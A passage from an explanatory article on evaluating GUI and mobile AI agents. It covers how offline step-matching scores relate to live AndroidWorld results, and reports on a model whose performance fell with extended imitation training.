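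To find out what had gone wrong, Caccia and colleagues examined that version's attempts at three points in its training. It did best after 5,120 training samples. After 10,240 samples it completed only one task and had stopped writing out its reasoning before acting. On a task that involved changing the current user, it always began by clicking an element called "a324". That action came from an example in the prompt and had nothing to do with the page.

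The researchers suggest two causes. One is drift, which can affect any model trained only on others' attempts and which ordinary step-matching would mostly miss. The other is that training had damaged the model's original reasoning ability.

These results show that a developer who keeps training until imitation stops improving may end up with a worse agent. They come from one small model, with two training runs for each setting, so they don't show how often this happens.

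### When the two kinds of score agree

Offline and live scores agree best for closely related models. Among the five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Lu and colleagues compared, AndroidControl accuracy predicts AndroidWorld scores with an R² of 0.83. Adding the four models from other developers lowers R² to 0.50. Within the Qwen family, SOP has an R² of 0.87, only slightly higher than that of ordinary accuracy, so it helps mostly when comparing models from different developers.

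A likely reason is that related models behave alike. If they all tap an app's back arrow where the recording uses Android's back button, they all lose the same points and their order doesn't change. Models from different developers may take different routes, and the one that acts most like the annotator then has an advantage offline. UI-Venus, for example, scored 8.6 points higher than GUI-Owl-7B on offline step-matching in the Xiaomi-led study but half a point lower on AndroidWorld.

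Offline and online scores are also more likely to agree on short tasks, because an agent has few chances in five steps to depart from the recorded route or to make a mistake and correct it. It has many more chances in a task with hundreds of steps, and it may also need to ask the user a question, which a recording can't answer. None of these studies compared offline scores with results on tasks as long as those in OSWorld 2.0.

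These studies also provide little evidence about today's best agents. No model in the AndroidWorld comparisons scored above 67%, while the leading agents now score close to 100%. Their AndroidWorld scores are so close together that an offline test would have almost no differences to predict.
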